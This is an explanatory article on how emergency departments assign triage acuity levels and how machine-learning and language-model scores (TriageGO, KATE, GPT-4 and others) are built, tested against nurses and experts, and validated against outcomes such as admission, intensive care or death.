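# Machine-learning acuity scores in emergency department triage: how they are validated and what their errors do

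## How emergency departments decide who is seen first

Emergency departments triage patients, or sort them by how urgently they need care, because patients often arrive faster than rooms and doctors become available. In many countries, a nurse assigns each patient an acuity level within minutes of arrival, usually from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Researchers and companies have built machine-learning models that use the same initial information as the nurse to estimate a patient's risk of a serious outcome, such as intensive care or death. Software can convert this estimate, called an acuity score, into a recommended level for the nurse. How much the score can improve triage depends on how well nurses assign levels without it.

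Axios' *Americans spend more than 2.5 hours in the ER* (2026) cites federal figures showing that more than 20% of US patients waited longer than their triage level recommends, and about 2% left before being seen.

### From the door to a room

A training case in the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) describes a 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain, vomiting and constipation. According to the association's position statement, *Triage Qualifications and Competency* (Proehl, 2025), the person who triages her should have at least a registered nurse's training, a year of emergency experience and a course in triage. The nurse asks about her symptoms, medical history and medicines. She once had back surgery and takes no medicines. The nurse then records her vital signs: temperature 36.5°C, heart rate 102, 16 breaths a minute, blood pressure 132/80 and oxygen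 saturation 99%. The triage record consists of these entries, her age, how she arrived and the nurse's own note.

Triage usually takes only a few minutes. EP Monthly describes a group of 32,000 patients in Europe, 85% of whom had been triaged within ten minutes of arrival. The process itself took under five minutes in 98% of cases. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, which covered 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, it took an average of 2.4 minutes. The American College of Emergency Physicians and Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Department Triage* (2025) recommends keeping triage short by asking only questions that help set the patient's priority and leaving general screening until afterwards. The triage record is therefore deliberately brief, and a model that scores patients on arrival has little other information to use.

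The acuity level then determines where the patient goes. A level 1 patient goes straight to a treatment room, where the team starts work even if nobody has yet taken a full set of vital signs. For a level 2 patient, the triage nurse alerts the nurse in charge, who tries to find a bed quickly. Many departments send level 4 and 5 patients to a fast track, a separate area for minor problems. Level 3 patients, such as the woman with abdominal pain, need the main treatment area but don't have priority for its next free room, so they sit in the waiting room.

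### The four decision points

The patient's level comes from the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association, which now owns the ESI, says 94% of US emergency departments use it. The nurse works through four decision points in order and stops early for the sickest patients.

At point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or an injection for a severe allergic reaction. If so, the patient is level 1.

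At point B, the nurse looks for patients who are not yet in immediate danger but could be. A patient goes to level 2 if the situation is high-risk, if there is new confusion or lethargy, or if pain or distress is severe. Chest pain that might be a heart attack qualifies, as does fever in someone on chemotherapy. Much of this depends on the nurse's judgement. A patient who rates the pain of an injured limb at 10 out of 10 can wait with ice and painkillers if nerves and circulation are intact, but a patient in severe pain from a kidney stone should be level 2. The handbook cites research by Ivanov and colleagues that found nurses were about 43% accurate at this step.

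Patients who have not yet been assigned a level reach point C, which sorts them by expected workload rather than risk. The nurse predicts how many types of "resource" each patient will need before a doctor can decide on discharge, admission or transfer. Blood and urine tests together count as one type, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Intravenous fluids count as a resource, but tablets do not. Patients expected to need no resources are assigned level 5, those expected to need one are assigned level 4, and those expected to need two or more are assigned level 3.

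Point D checks that answer to catch patients who look well but are not. For an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider. The 34-year-old's heart rate is just over the limit and nothing else is abnormal, so the handbook leaves her at level 3. It moves another woman with abdominal pain up to level 2. She is 28, her last period was eight weeks ago, her heart rate is 120 and her blood pressure is 92/50. She could be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy.

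Other countries use different five-level scales. The best known are the Manchester Triage System, the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale and the Australasian Triage Scale. South Korea uses the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale, adapted from the Canadian one. Unlike the ESI, the Manchester, Canadian and Australasian scales set a time for each level within which a doctor should see the patient. The choice of scale also seems to matter for safety. *Comment on van Wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) cites a comparison in which in-hospital mortality in the least urgent category was 0.8% under the ESI, 6.3% under Manchester and 12.4% under a Dutch standard.

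### Why level 3 fills up and waits longest

Triage places more than half of US patients in level 3. ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* puts the share at 50 to 70%. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of the ESI, found that it was 61.4%.

The resource count explains much of this. A modern hospital will ordinarily give an adult with a stomach ache a blood test and a scan, and those two types of resource are enough for level 3. Level 3 also takes in some level 2 patients, who are easily downgraded when there is no bed for them. The Emergency Nurses Association complains that nurses in crowded departments have tended to set the level by the beds available, and that colleagues press them to downgrade patients. The association removed some wording from the latest version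 of the scale partly to discourage this.

This group is very mixed. *NHAMCS Validation of Emergency Severity Index* found in national survey data from 2009 to 2011 that its members, as a whole, need more care than patients in less urgent groups. Still, most will go home, and a few are in serious danger.

Level 3 patients also wait the longest, according to an analysis of more than 250 million US visits reported in Physician's Weekly. Over 100 million of those visits were at level 3. Level 3 patients compete for the same rooms as patients at levels 1 and 2, and every new arrival at those levels goes ahead of them. Where there is a fast track, patients at levels 4 and 5 wait in a separate queue. *Does Practice Match Protocol* points out that a less urgent patient can therefore see a clinician before a more urgent one who arrived at about the same time. The ESI gives no rule for ranking one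 level 3 patient against another.

### How often nurses get the level wrong

Judging whether a triage level is wrong requires a reference standard, which may be a later outcome or an expert's judgement. Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the reference standard supports, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one.

Sax and colleagues studied records of 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Their simplest test treats level 1 or 2 as a prediction that the patient will need a critical intervention, such as a breathing tube or certain emergency drugs, and checks whether the patient did. The results below are approximate and scaled to 10,000 visits.

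| | Critical intervention | No critical intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse chose level 1 or 2 | 203 | 1,609 |
| Nurse chose level 3, 4 or 5 | 105 | 8,083 |

These counts follow from the published rates and the number of patients at each level, so the smaller ones could be off by ten or so. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the alarm went off: 203 out of 308, or 65.9%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it did not go off: 8,083 out of 9,692, or 83.4%. The 105 patients in the lower left are the worrying ones, because they had the outcome but no alarm. Sax and colleagues mention patients at level 4 with strokes that needed clot-dissolving treatment, and patients at level 3 with septic shock who needed a breathing tube. The 1,609 alarms in the upper right, for patients without the outcome, are not all mistakes, because level 2 is for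 patients who might deteriorate, and many of them won't.

Sax and colleagues used a finer definition for their main result. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses ranked the treatments in the hospital's electronic records by how critical they are, and combined that ranking with the ESI's resource count. A level 3 patient counted as undertriaged after any intervention in the top two ranks. A level 2 patient counted as undertriaged after one in the top rank, which mostly meant a lifesaving measure within an hour of arrival. A level 4 or 5 patient counted as undertriaged after using more resources than the level allows or being admitted to hospital. A level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two resources counted as overtriaged. Reviewers who could not see the computed classifications checked 200 patient charts and agreed with the definition in 96% of cases.

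By this measure nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. Overtriage made up 28.9% and undertriage 3.3%.

Most of those errors are overtriage, so they don't mean that nurses endangered a third of their patients. The definition assumes that the nurse could have known exactly what each patient would need, and a good part of the overtriage must be patients for whom a nurse expected two tests and a doctor ordered one. Doctors differ up to twofold in how much they order. The study also counted the undertriage it classed as meaningful, chiefly critical interventions in patients at level 3 or 4, and found 57,794 such visits, about 1.1% of the total. It left out patients who went home before a clinician saw them, and nobody knows how many of those had the wrong level. It also covers version 4 of the ESI, which the association replaced in 2023.

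Undertriage rates varied threefold across the 21 departments. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients.

Two follow-up studies used the same hospitals and years. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,929 patients with bleeding around the brain, a tear in the aorta, or a major heart attack, and classed 36.7% as undertriaged. That figure includes heart attack patients at level 2 who received prompt care, reaching the catheterization laboratory within an hour, so the share at level 3 or below is easier to interpret. That share was 20.8% overall and 39.2% for bleeding around the brain. *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2026) returned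 to the full set of visits and found that high-acuity patients given too low a level waited eight minutes longer for care than those given the right level.

Triage is less accurate for children on the same kind of measure. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) covered more than a million visits in Northern California. According to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage*, nurses chose the right level in 34.1% of those visits, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* found similar rates in 74,564 behavioral health visits.

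Smaller studies that measured accuracy in other ways give very different numbers. *Exploring the Relationship among Nurse-Specific Factors and Triage Accuracy* includes a review of 14 studies in which nurses were right between 59.3% and 82% of the time. It also reports a check of 100 charts against the ESI handbook that found more undertriage (25%) than overtriage (8%), the reverse of the Kaiser result. In the 145-patient heart and lung study, which judged triage by admission to a critical-care unit, ESI undertriage was 1.3% and overtriage 65.5%. So there is no single error rate for nurses that a model could beat. In the larger studies, though, the ESI consistently missed a substantial minority of critically ill patients.

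### What the record holds and the level discards

Some of those patients probably could not have been identified on arrival, but the records of others may already have contained warning signs. The ESI uses one heart-rate limit for all adults, and however the nurse interprets the reading, the result is a single-digit level. The handbook's examples of level 3 include the 34-year-old with vomiting, a 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen, and a 45-year-old whose leg swelled up after a 12-hour car trip. The last two could have appendicitis and a blood clot, respectively. All three patients get the same level, though their records are quite different. A model can combine all the entries in a record into a risk score on a continuous scale, which would at least let staff put level 3 patients in some order.

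There is decent evidence that triage does not use some useful information. In the Kaiser data, the relative risk of undertriage was 30% higher for patients taking insulin or a related class of diabetes drugs and 37% higher for those with a recent stay in intensive care. Hospitals often have this information on file before the patient arrives. Among level 3 patients identified as undertriaged because they received an emergency drug, nearly half had received concentrated sugar solution, a treatment for low blood sugar. More than half of those given the solution were taking insulin or the related drugs.

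Levin and colleagues trained a model, e-triage, on 172,726 adult visits. Hamilton, Strauss and colleagues (2021) report in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence* that patients whom the model would have moved up from the nurse's level were five times more likely to need critical care or emergency surgery, and twice as likely to be admitted to hospital. Patients it would have moved down had these outcomes less often. Levin is a co-author of that review, so it is not independent, and the comparison used past visits in which no nurse had seen the model's output.

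## From the triage record to a recommended level

E-triage is now a commercial product called TriageGO. It started at Johns Hopkins University as HopScore, a decision-tree tool that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded from 2015 to 2018. According to AHRQ's *HopScore*, the Johns Hopkins team then built it into the electronic patient record under the name e-triage. Scott Levin, one of its developers, co-founded a company around it in 2017. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022) reports that Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics business, later bought the company. Most public descriptions of the design come from people with a stake in it. A disclosure in ACEP Now lists Levin, his co-developer Jeremiah Hinson and Johns Hopkins as entitled to royalties.

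### What TriageGO takes in and what it predicts

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs as the patient's age and sex, way of arrival, chief complaint, active medical problems and five vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure. Nurses collect nearly all of this anyway, and Hinson says in Brooks's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* that the developers chose the inputs for that reason. The software looks up the medical problems in the patient's electronic record. If the hospital has no history for the patient, the model accounts for the gap.

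The published list includes no medicines. Diabetes would count as a medical problem, but insulin treatment, which Sax and colleagues linked to undertriage, would not appear separately.

TriageGO uses these inputs to predict three risks: a critical-care outcome (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. Levin and colleagues define emergency surgery as any operation in an operating room within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next.

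Surgery needs its own prediction because some patients in great danger are never admitted to intensive care. For example, the nurses' handbook describes a 28-year-old with a possible ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Surgeons could stop the bleeding within hours and send her to an ordinary ward. A model that predicted only intensive care or death would learn from patients like her that similar triage records indicate fairly low risk.

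### How a forest of trees produces a risk

The research version of e-triage used a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions about the record. The computer uses data from past visits to choose each question, taking the one that best separates patients who had the outcome from patients who didn't. Suppose a tree asks first whether oxygen saturation is below 94% and then whether the patient is over 65. If 500 past patients fit both descriptions and 30 of them needed critical care, the tree's estimate for the next such patient is 30 out of 500, or 6%.

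A single tree is unreliable, since a slightly different set of past patients could have produced different questions. A random forest therefore grows hundreds of trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the visits, and at each question it can choose only from a random selection of entries. The forest's prediction is the average of the trees' estimates.

Boosting, the main alternative, builds decision trees one after another. Each new tree is trained to reduce the errors of the earlier ones, and the prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs.

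Either method can pick up combinations that a fixed limit can't capture. A tree can treat a heart rate of 105 as unremarkable in a feverish 25-year-old and as a warning in an 80-year-old, but only if the training data contain enough patients of both kinds. TriageGO's developers train the models separately for each hospital on its own past visits.

### From three risks to one level

The software then uses thresholds to turn the three percentages into a level from 1 to 5. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the risk of admission.

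This second step departs further from the ESI because it replaces the nurse's count of expected tests with an estimate of where the patient will end up. In ACEP Now, Hinson and Levin compare a 20-year-old with chest pain to an elderly patient with chest pain. The ESI can put both in level 3 with the same priority, although their risks are very different. The younger patient will probably go home, so a low admission risk can move that patient to level 4 or 5, whatever tests the doctor orders. Levin told Medical Xpress (2017) that the original aim was to separate the patients grouped in level 3.

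The risk thresholds for level 2 have to be low. In the 172,726 visits in the e-triage study, only 1.7% of patients at level 3 needed critical care or an emergency procedure. Among the level 3 patients whom the model would have moved up, 6.2% did. A threshold of 50% would leave almost all of these patients at level 3.

Someone has to choose the exact cutoffs between levels, because the data don't determine them. For their first comparison with the ESI, the developers chose cutoffs that put the same share of patients at each level as nurse triage did, which is convenient for research. A hospital could also choose them based on how many extra level 2 patients its staff can see promptly, or how many missed cases it will accept.

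Kaiser Permanente in Northern California is building a tool that may avoid some of this. AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* describes models that predict critical illness, admission and suitability for the fast track, developed on more than six million visits. The team expects to show nurses the predicted risks themselves. A nurse who sees "5%" can tell that a patient only just reached level 2, which isn't clear from the level alone.

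TriageGO shows a recommended level with a plain-language explanation. In a few seconds, the software calculates how much each entry in the record raised or lowered the prediction, using a method called Shapley Additive Explanations, and summarizes the result for the nurse. The explanation covers only how the model calculated the score, so a nurse can learn from it that age raised the score, but not whether the patient is ill.

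The nurse then accepts the recommendation or enters a different level. When Johns Hopkins introduced e-triage, nurses also assigned an ESI level, which matched the e-triage level 80% of the time. Levin and colleagues write that nurses keep their autonomy, but Hinson says in Brooks that most hospitals using the tool let nurses move only one level up or down from the recommendation.

### One patient, worked through

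The following patient, his risks and the thresholds are all invented.

A 71-year-old man arrives by car with a cough and three days of weakness. His temperature is 38.1°C, his heart rate 104, his breathing rate 22, his oxygen saturation 93% and his systolic blood pressure 108. His electronic record lists chronic kidney disease. Under the ESI, his heart rate and breathing rate are just over the limits at decision point D, so the nurse should consider level 2 but may settle on level 3.

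| Predicted outcome | His risk | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Critical care | 5.2% | 5% for level 2, 25% for level 1 |
| Emergency surgery | 0.4% | 5% for level 2, 25% for level 1 |
| Admission | 58% | 4% for level 4, 20% for level 3 |

His critical-care risk of 5.2% is above the 5% threshold, so the recommended level is 2. His admission risk doesn't affect the level, because the software uses it only for patients below both level 2 thresholds.

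The explanation starts from the average risk among the hospital's patients, say 1.5%. His oxygen saturation adds 1.3 percentage points, his age 1.1, his breathing rate 0.7, his kidney disease 0.5 and his heart rate 0.4. His complaint, a cough, subtracts 0.3 because most people with a cough do well, which brings his estimated risk to 5.2%. The nurse might read that low oxygen, age and fast breathing were the main reasons for level 2.

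Suppose the hospital has too many level 2 patients and raises the threshold from 5% to 6%. The man's risk is still 5.2%, but he no longer qualifies for level 2. The software then checks his admission risk, which is well over 20%, and recommends level 3, so he goes to the waiting room instead of the next free bed.

Everyone else with a risk between 5% and 6% also drops to level 3. If the department sees 200 patients a day and 3% of them fall in that range, this affects six patients a day. If the predictions are right, about one in 18 of them will need critical care or die. That is about one patient every three days. In exchange, the patients still at level 2 compete with six fewer people a day for beds.

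A small change in a measurement can have the same effect. If the finger sensor had read 94%, oxygen might have contributed 0.9 points instead of 1.3. His risk would then be 4.8%, and he would be at level 3 under the original threshold.

### KATE, which learns from triage levels

TriageGO's models are trained on what happened to past patients, whereas Mednition's tool, KATE, is trained on the ESI levels that people assigned to them. KATE estimates the level a skilled triage nurse would choose, without predicting intensive care or admission.

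Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, built KATE with boosted trees on 147,052 visits to two US hospitals. To avoid copying the nurses' mistakes, the team had a specialist emergency nurse and two emergency physicians review records on which an early version of the model disagreed with the nurse. They reviewed 19,652 records and changed the nurse's level in 59%. Training on the corrected levels improved KATE's accuracy at level 2 by 17%.

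The other 87% or so of the records kept the nurse's level. If nurses habitually made a certain mistake and the early model had learned it from them, its level matched the nurse's and nobody reviewed the record.

For the test, three clinicians read a separate random sample of records without seeing the original levels, discussed their disagreements and agreed on a correct level for 729 patients. KATE assigned the correct level to 75.9% of these patients, and the hospitals' nurses to 59.8%. The three clinicians' individual ratings matched the agreed level 75.3% of the time on average. Among the 145 patients who belonged at level 2, KATE was right 80% of the time and the nurses 41.4%. Only five patients belonged at level 1, of whom KATE rated three correctly and the nurses none.

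These differences are large, but the test somewhat favoured KATE. The study's clinical team both corrected the training records and set the correct answers for the test, so KATE had learned that team's way of applying the ESI. Mednition paid for the work, and nearly all the authors were its employees or contractors.

Ivanov and colleagues make a good case against predicting outcomes. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs an injection within minutes but may go home the same evening. The same can be true of a patient with an opioid overdose or an attack of low blood sugar. A model trained to predict intensive care, surgery and admission may learn to rate such patients as low-risk, because their recorded outcomes look like those of patients who were never in danger. These cases are not negligible, since low blood sugar was common among the undertriaged level 3 patients in the Kaiser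 study who had received an emergency drug. Ivanov and colleagues also object that outcome models ignore the resource count, on which ESI levels 3 to 5 depend, and use ad hoc thresholds.

Losing the resource count matters less than they suggest, because it sends such different patients to level 3. A model that imitated expert triage perfectly would still group these patients together. The experts in the KATE study put 277 of the 729 test patients at level 3, more than at any other level. Such a model would also miss any danger that experts routinely overlook, which a model trained on outcomes might detect.

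Hospitals may also find KATE easier to adopt because it leaves the ESI in place. The Emergency Nurses Association has partnered with Mednition, and Brooks reports that more than 20 health systems use KATE.

### Getting the nurse's words into the score

A decision tree can split patients by heart rate, but text such as "SOB since this am, worse lying flat" has to be converted into entries it can use. To extract terms, KATE's software picks out the noun phrases in the text, tries their words in different combinations and looks them up in the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical dictionaries. Each match becomes an entry that is either present or absent. "Chest pain", "denies chest pain" and "history of myocardial infarction" give three different entries. A separate step sorts durations, so that "3 days" and "a few days" both count as days.

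The average record yielded about 13 such terms. Two reviewers checked the extraction on 800 records and found 98.5% of the terms correct. The method is easy to inspect because anyone can look up which terms the software found, but it omits any phrase that has no match in the dictionaries.

Learned text representations don't need a dictionary of synonyms. A language model such as BERT, trained on large amounts of text, converts a whole note into a list of numbers, and notes with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Can't catch her breath" therefore ends up close to "short of breath". But no single number has a meaning that a nurse could check.

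*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* describes a model that predicts admission. It combines boosted trees for vital signs and medical history with Bio-Clinical BERT, a version of BERT adapted to medical text, for triage notes. The researchers trained the model on 1.8 million visits from 2019 to 2023 and tested it on 46,912 new visits in the autumn of 2024.

### Language models as triage scorers

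Large language models can skip the conversion and work from the text alone. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes an early large test at the University of California, San Francisco. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the symptoms of two patients at a time and asked which one was more urgent. Across 10,000 pairs, it picked the patient with the more urgent ESI level 89% of the time. On 500 pairs that a physician also judged, GPT-4 was right in 88% and the physician in 86%.

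Comparing two patients was an easier task than triage, and guessing would have scored 50%. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) reports that the researchers balanced the pairs across all ten combinations of two different levels, so level 1 was paired with level 5 as often as level 2 was with level 3. Only four in ten pairs involved neighbouring levels. No pair contained two level 3 patients, although that comparison would help most in a crowded waiting room. The text also came from physicians' notes, written after triage and with more information.

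*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 914 cases from five public collections, mostly patients' own messages and short case descriptions. For each case, the models chose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Emergency physicians set most of the reference answers, with five of them judging each case. On the 527 clear cases, accuracy ranged from 53.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leading companies have since released stronger models.

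The models also erred in different directions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated urgency too low in 2.5% of cases and too high in 18.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated it too low in 16.5% and too high in 5.5%. All the models rated urgency too low more often when they answered in ordinary conversation instead of picking a category. Linzmayer and colleagues describe a common failure in emergencies, in which the model began with softer advice, such as calling a doctor, and only later explained when to go to the emergency department. A hospital that uses a language model for triage would do better to ask it for a triage level than for advice.

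The physicians disagreed with each other on another 217 cases, while the models' answers were generally more uniform. That is a drawback in a triage tool, because a nurse would want to know which patients are hard to judge.

AcuityBench can't show how well these models would triage inside a hospital. Its most urgent category is "go to the emergency department now", while the ESI levels sort patients who have already arrived.

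Two other studies from 2026 did use hospital records and the ESI. Both looked at small open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data to an outside company. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 117,247 visits to a children's hospital to predict the levels nurses had assigned. They tested it on 353 well-documented visits.

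| Model | Disagreed with the nurse | Less urgent than the nurse | More urgent than the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, further trained | 25.9% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| BERT, further trained | 29.3% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Random forest | 33.0% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 51.7% | 20.7% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 7.4% | 49.6% |

Training on local records made far more difference than the choice of model. GPT-4o, a much larger model without that training, did worst. The best model beat BERT, a far older and smaller design, by about 12 children. Giving the trained model passages from the ESI handbook made it much worse and raised disagreement to 66.2%.

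Physicians who reviewed the first 100 test cases disagreed with the nurse in 26% of them, so the trained model, at 25.9%, is already about as close to the nurses as the physicians are. The study's figures can't show which disagreements are the model's mistakes and which are the nurses', so it is doubtful whether a lower figure would mean better triage.

Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, compared eight small models on 2,083 visits in a US hospital database. The best, after further training, matched the recorded ESI level in 66.0% of test cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got no such training, matched it in 62.7%. Both kinds of model did poorly on the sickest patients. Of 33 test patients at level 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified none and put 30 at level 2. A trained version of the small model Mistral-7B identified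 eight. These errors may matter less in practice, since staff often take level 1 patients straight to a room before anyone has a full record to score.

Zhang and colleagues took their text from discharge notes, which doctors complete at the end of a hospital stay. Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Discharge*, surveyed 46 papers on language processing in emergency care and warn that triage studies typically use records containing information from later in the visit, which inflates accuracy. Only five of the 46 papers dealt with triage, and none reported a system in use in an emergency department. The survey covers computer science research more than products, so KATE's spread to 20 health systems does not contradict it. But there is very little evidence on how the newer language models perform on notes as they stood when the nurse had to decide.

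### What nobody types in

Before asking the first question, a triage nurse can notice whether the patient walks in briskly or leans on a relative, whether their skin is grey, flushed or sweaty, and whether they have to stop for breath in the middle of a sentence. TriageGO's published inputs include none of these observations. KATE can use them if the nurse writes them down, but nurses seem to do so selectively. The software found 9,506 terms in the 800 records that reviewers checked for KATE, of which 789 were for level of consciousness and only 33 were for mood or behaviour.

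There is some evidence that written observations help. When Aljohani and colleagues removed the physical examination findings from the children's records, their best model's disagreement with nurses rose from 25.9% to 29.0%. The effect was modest, about the same as removing the vital signs, and it reflects only what someone had described in writing.

The invented 71-year-old might be chatting with his wife, or he might be grey and answering in single words. His record would be the same in both cases, and so would his predicted risk of 5.2%, which is in effect an average over past patients of both kinds. The nurse can see which kind he is. If the threshold had left him at level 3 and he looked ill, the nurse would only need to move him up one level.

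Nurses sometimes need to change the software's recommendation by more than one level. For example, the software might place a 45-year-old man with indigestion and normal vital signs at level 4. If he is sweating and pale, he could be having a heart attack and should be at level 2. At a hospital that lets nurses move only one level from the recommendation, the nurse could raise him only to level 3 and would have to find some other way to get him seen quickly.

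## What a score is checked against

No test measures how urgently a patient needed care on arrival. If a pale man with indigestion is having a heart attack, blood tests will probably show it within a few hours, but they won't show how soon he needed to be seen. Researchers who want to know whether a score works therefore have to choose a reference standard from what hospitals record.

Studies of triage systems differ widely in what they check triage decisions against. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (2019), a review covering 33 triage systems, found 47 studies that used hospital admission, 27 length of stay in the department, 14 resource use, 13 intensive care, 12 death in the department and 9 expert opinion. Most studies used more than one of these measures.

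### What nurses and experts decided

The easiest standard to obtain is the triage level the nurse assigned, which is already in every record. It can also reflect information missing from the rest of the record, because the nurse saw the patient and may have assigned a more urgent level because of grey skin that nobody wrote down.

A model that learns to copy nurses also copies their errors. In the KATE study by Ivanov and colleagues, a model that always matched the nurses would have scored 100% against the triage levels they assigned but 59.8% against the experts' levels. Scoring against the nurses' levels would also count a model's correction of a nurse's mistake as an error.

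Agreement among nurses doesn't show that their triage scores are correct, because people who learned the same rule can make the same mistake. Miles, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Using machine-learning risk prediction models to triage the acuity of undifferentiated patients*, cite a pooled estimate of 0.786 for agreement between different people using the ESI. This is fairly good on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

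Expert review can catch habitual errors. If the experts see only the triage information, as KATE's did, they also judge the decision by what the nurse could have known. Reviewers who read the whole chart know the outcome, which makes it hard for them to call a level 3 reasonable if the patient died.

The experts never see the patient, though. If a nurse chose level 2 because a man was sweating but didn't write that down, the experts may judge the choice wrong. Ivanov and colleagues drew 800 records for their test and dropped 71 because the documentation was too thin or the clinicians could not agree. Triage nurses have to give those patients a level too, so the published accuracy figures for both KATE and the nurses probably leave out some of the hardest cases.

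Experts can instead write a rule in advance and apply it to every visit. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* (2008) describes one that classed children as needing immediate care if they had abnormal vital signs or reduced consciousness. Johansson, Ekwall and colleagues (2023), in *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage*, object that checking triage against such a rule is circular. A triage scale with the same vital-sign limits could never be wrong. A machine-learning model that takes vital signs as inputs would only need to learn the rule.

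### Admission to hospital

More than half of the 92 models that Miles and colleagues reviewed predicted hospital admission. Admission is easy to count and common enough to give a model plenty of examples, and sicker patients are generally admitted more often.

Doctors also admit people for reasons that have little to do with urgency. An 85-year-old with a broken wrist who lives alone may stay overnight because she can't dress or cook for herself, while a 30-year-old with the same fracture goes home. When the wards are full, doctors may send home someone they would have admitted if a bed were free. If a model is trained on these decisions, its scores reflect age, home support and bed supply as well as illness.

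Johansson and colleagues asked 18 Swedish triage specialists to rate 68 outcomes as tests of the two most urgent triage levels. The specialists most clearly rejected ward admission, giving it a median rating of 1 out of 5. The researchers explain that many admissions are not time-critical.

This problem is less serious for TriageGO, which uses admission risk only to separate levels 3, 4 and 5. It could still put the 85-year-old ahead of the 30-year-old. That order may well be right, since a long wait is harder on a frail person, but admission data can't establish it.

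### Intensive care or death

A critical-care outcome is harder to dispute as a sign of serious illness, because few people would argue that someone who died or entered intensive care that day had a minor problem. Hospitals also record the time of both events.

Studies define critical illness differently, so two models described as predicting it may be predicting different outcomes. Miles and colleagues tabulated ten studies of critical illness and found eight different components in their definitions, including direct transfer to an operating room, severe sepsis and injury scores. Four studies used a single component, and one combined four.

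Even the standard outcome, intensive care or death, combines two rather different groups of patients. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) covers 361,927 adult visits to a hospital in Rome. Within 24 hours, 1,452 patients had died and 2,880 had entered intensive care, but only 94 were in both groups. The median age was 81 among those who died and 68 among those who went to intensive care.

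The triage categories nurses assigned predicted intensive care better than any of five early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs. But they predicted death less well than four of the five scores.

Bonadia and colleagues suggest that triage may influence who gets an intensive care bed, in which case the nurses were partly predicting the effect of their own decisions. They also suggest that nurses may pick out patients whom fast treatment could help, rather than those most likely to die. The data can't show which explanation is right. If the second is, a model trained only on deaths could predict deaths better than nurses do and still be a worse guide to who should be treated first.

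### Severity and urgency

Challen, Bradburn and Goodacre (2015), in *Development and validation of a score to identify in the Emergency Department*, distinguish severity, the risk of a bad outcome, from urgency, which is how much the patient stands to gain from prompt care. Their example of severity is a patient with metastatic cancer, who may be dying but whose survival might not change at all if a doctor came ten minutes sooner. They illustrate urgency with angioedema, a swelling of the face that can close the airway, because a patient who has it may go home well after prompt treatment.

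Urgency also depends on what medicine can do. *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* gives the example of stroke, which became more urgent once doctors had drugs that dissolve clots, although the disease arguably became no more severe.

Challen and colleagues measured the difference at a hospital in Sheffield, among patients who came by ambulance and either died in the department or stayed in hospital. They reviewed the notes of 398 such patients and sorted the patients by what happened to them within seven days.

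| Outcome within seven days | Patients |
|---|---|
| Died, after a decision in the first 24 hours not to attempt resuscitation | 15 |
| Died, with no decision to limit care | 5 |
| Survived after a potentially lifesaving treatment | 79 |
| None of these | 299 |

A reference standard based on death would count the 20 of these patients who died, though the researchers classed 15 of those deaths as inevitable. It would leave out the 79 survivors, for whom speed may have mattered most.

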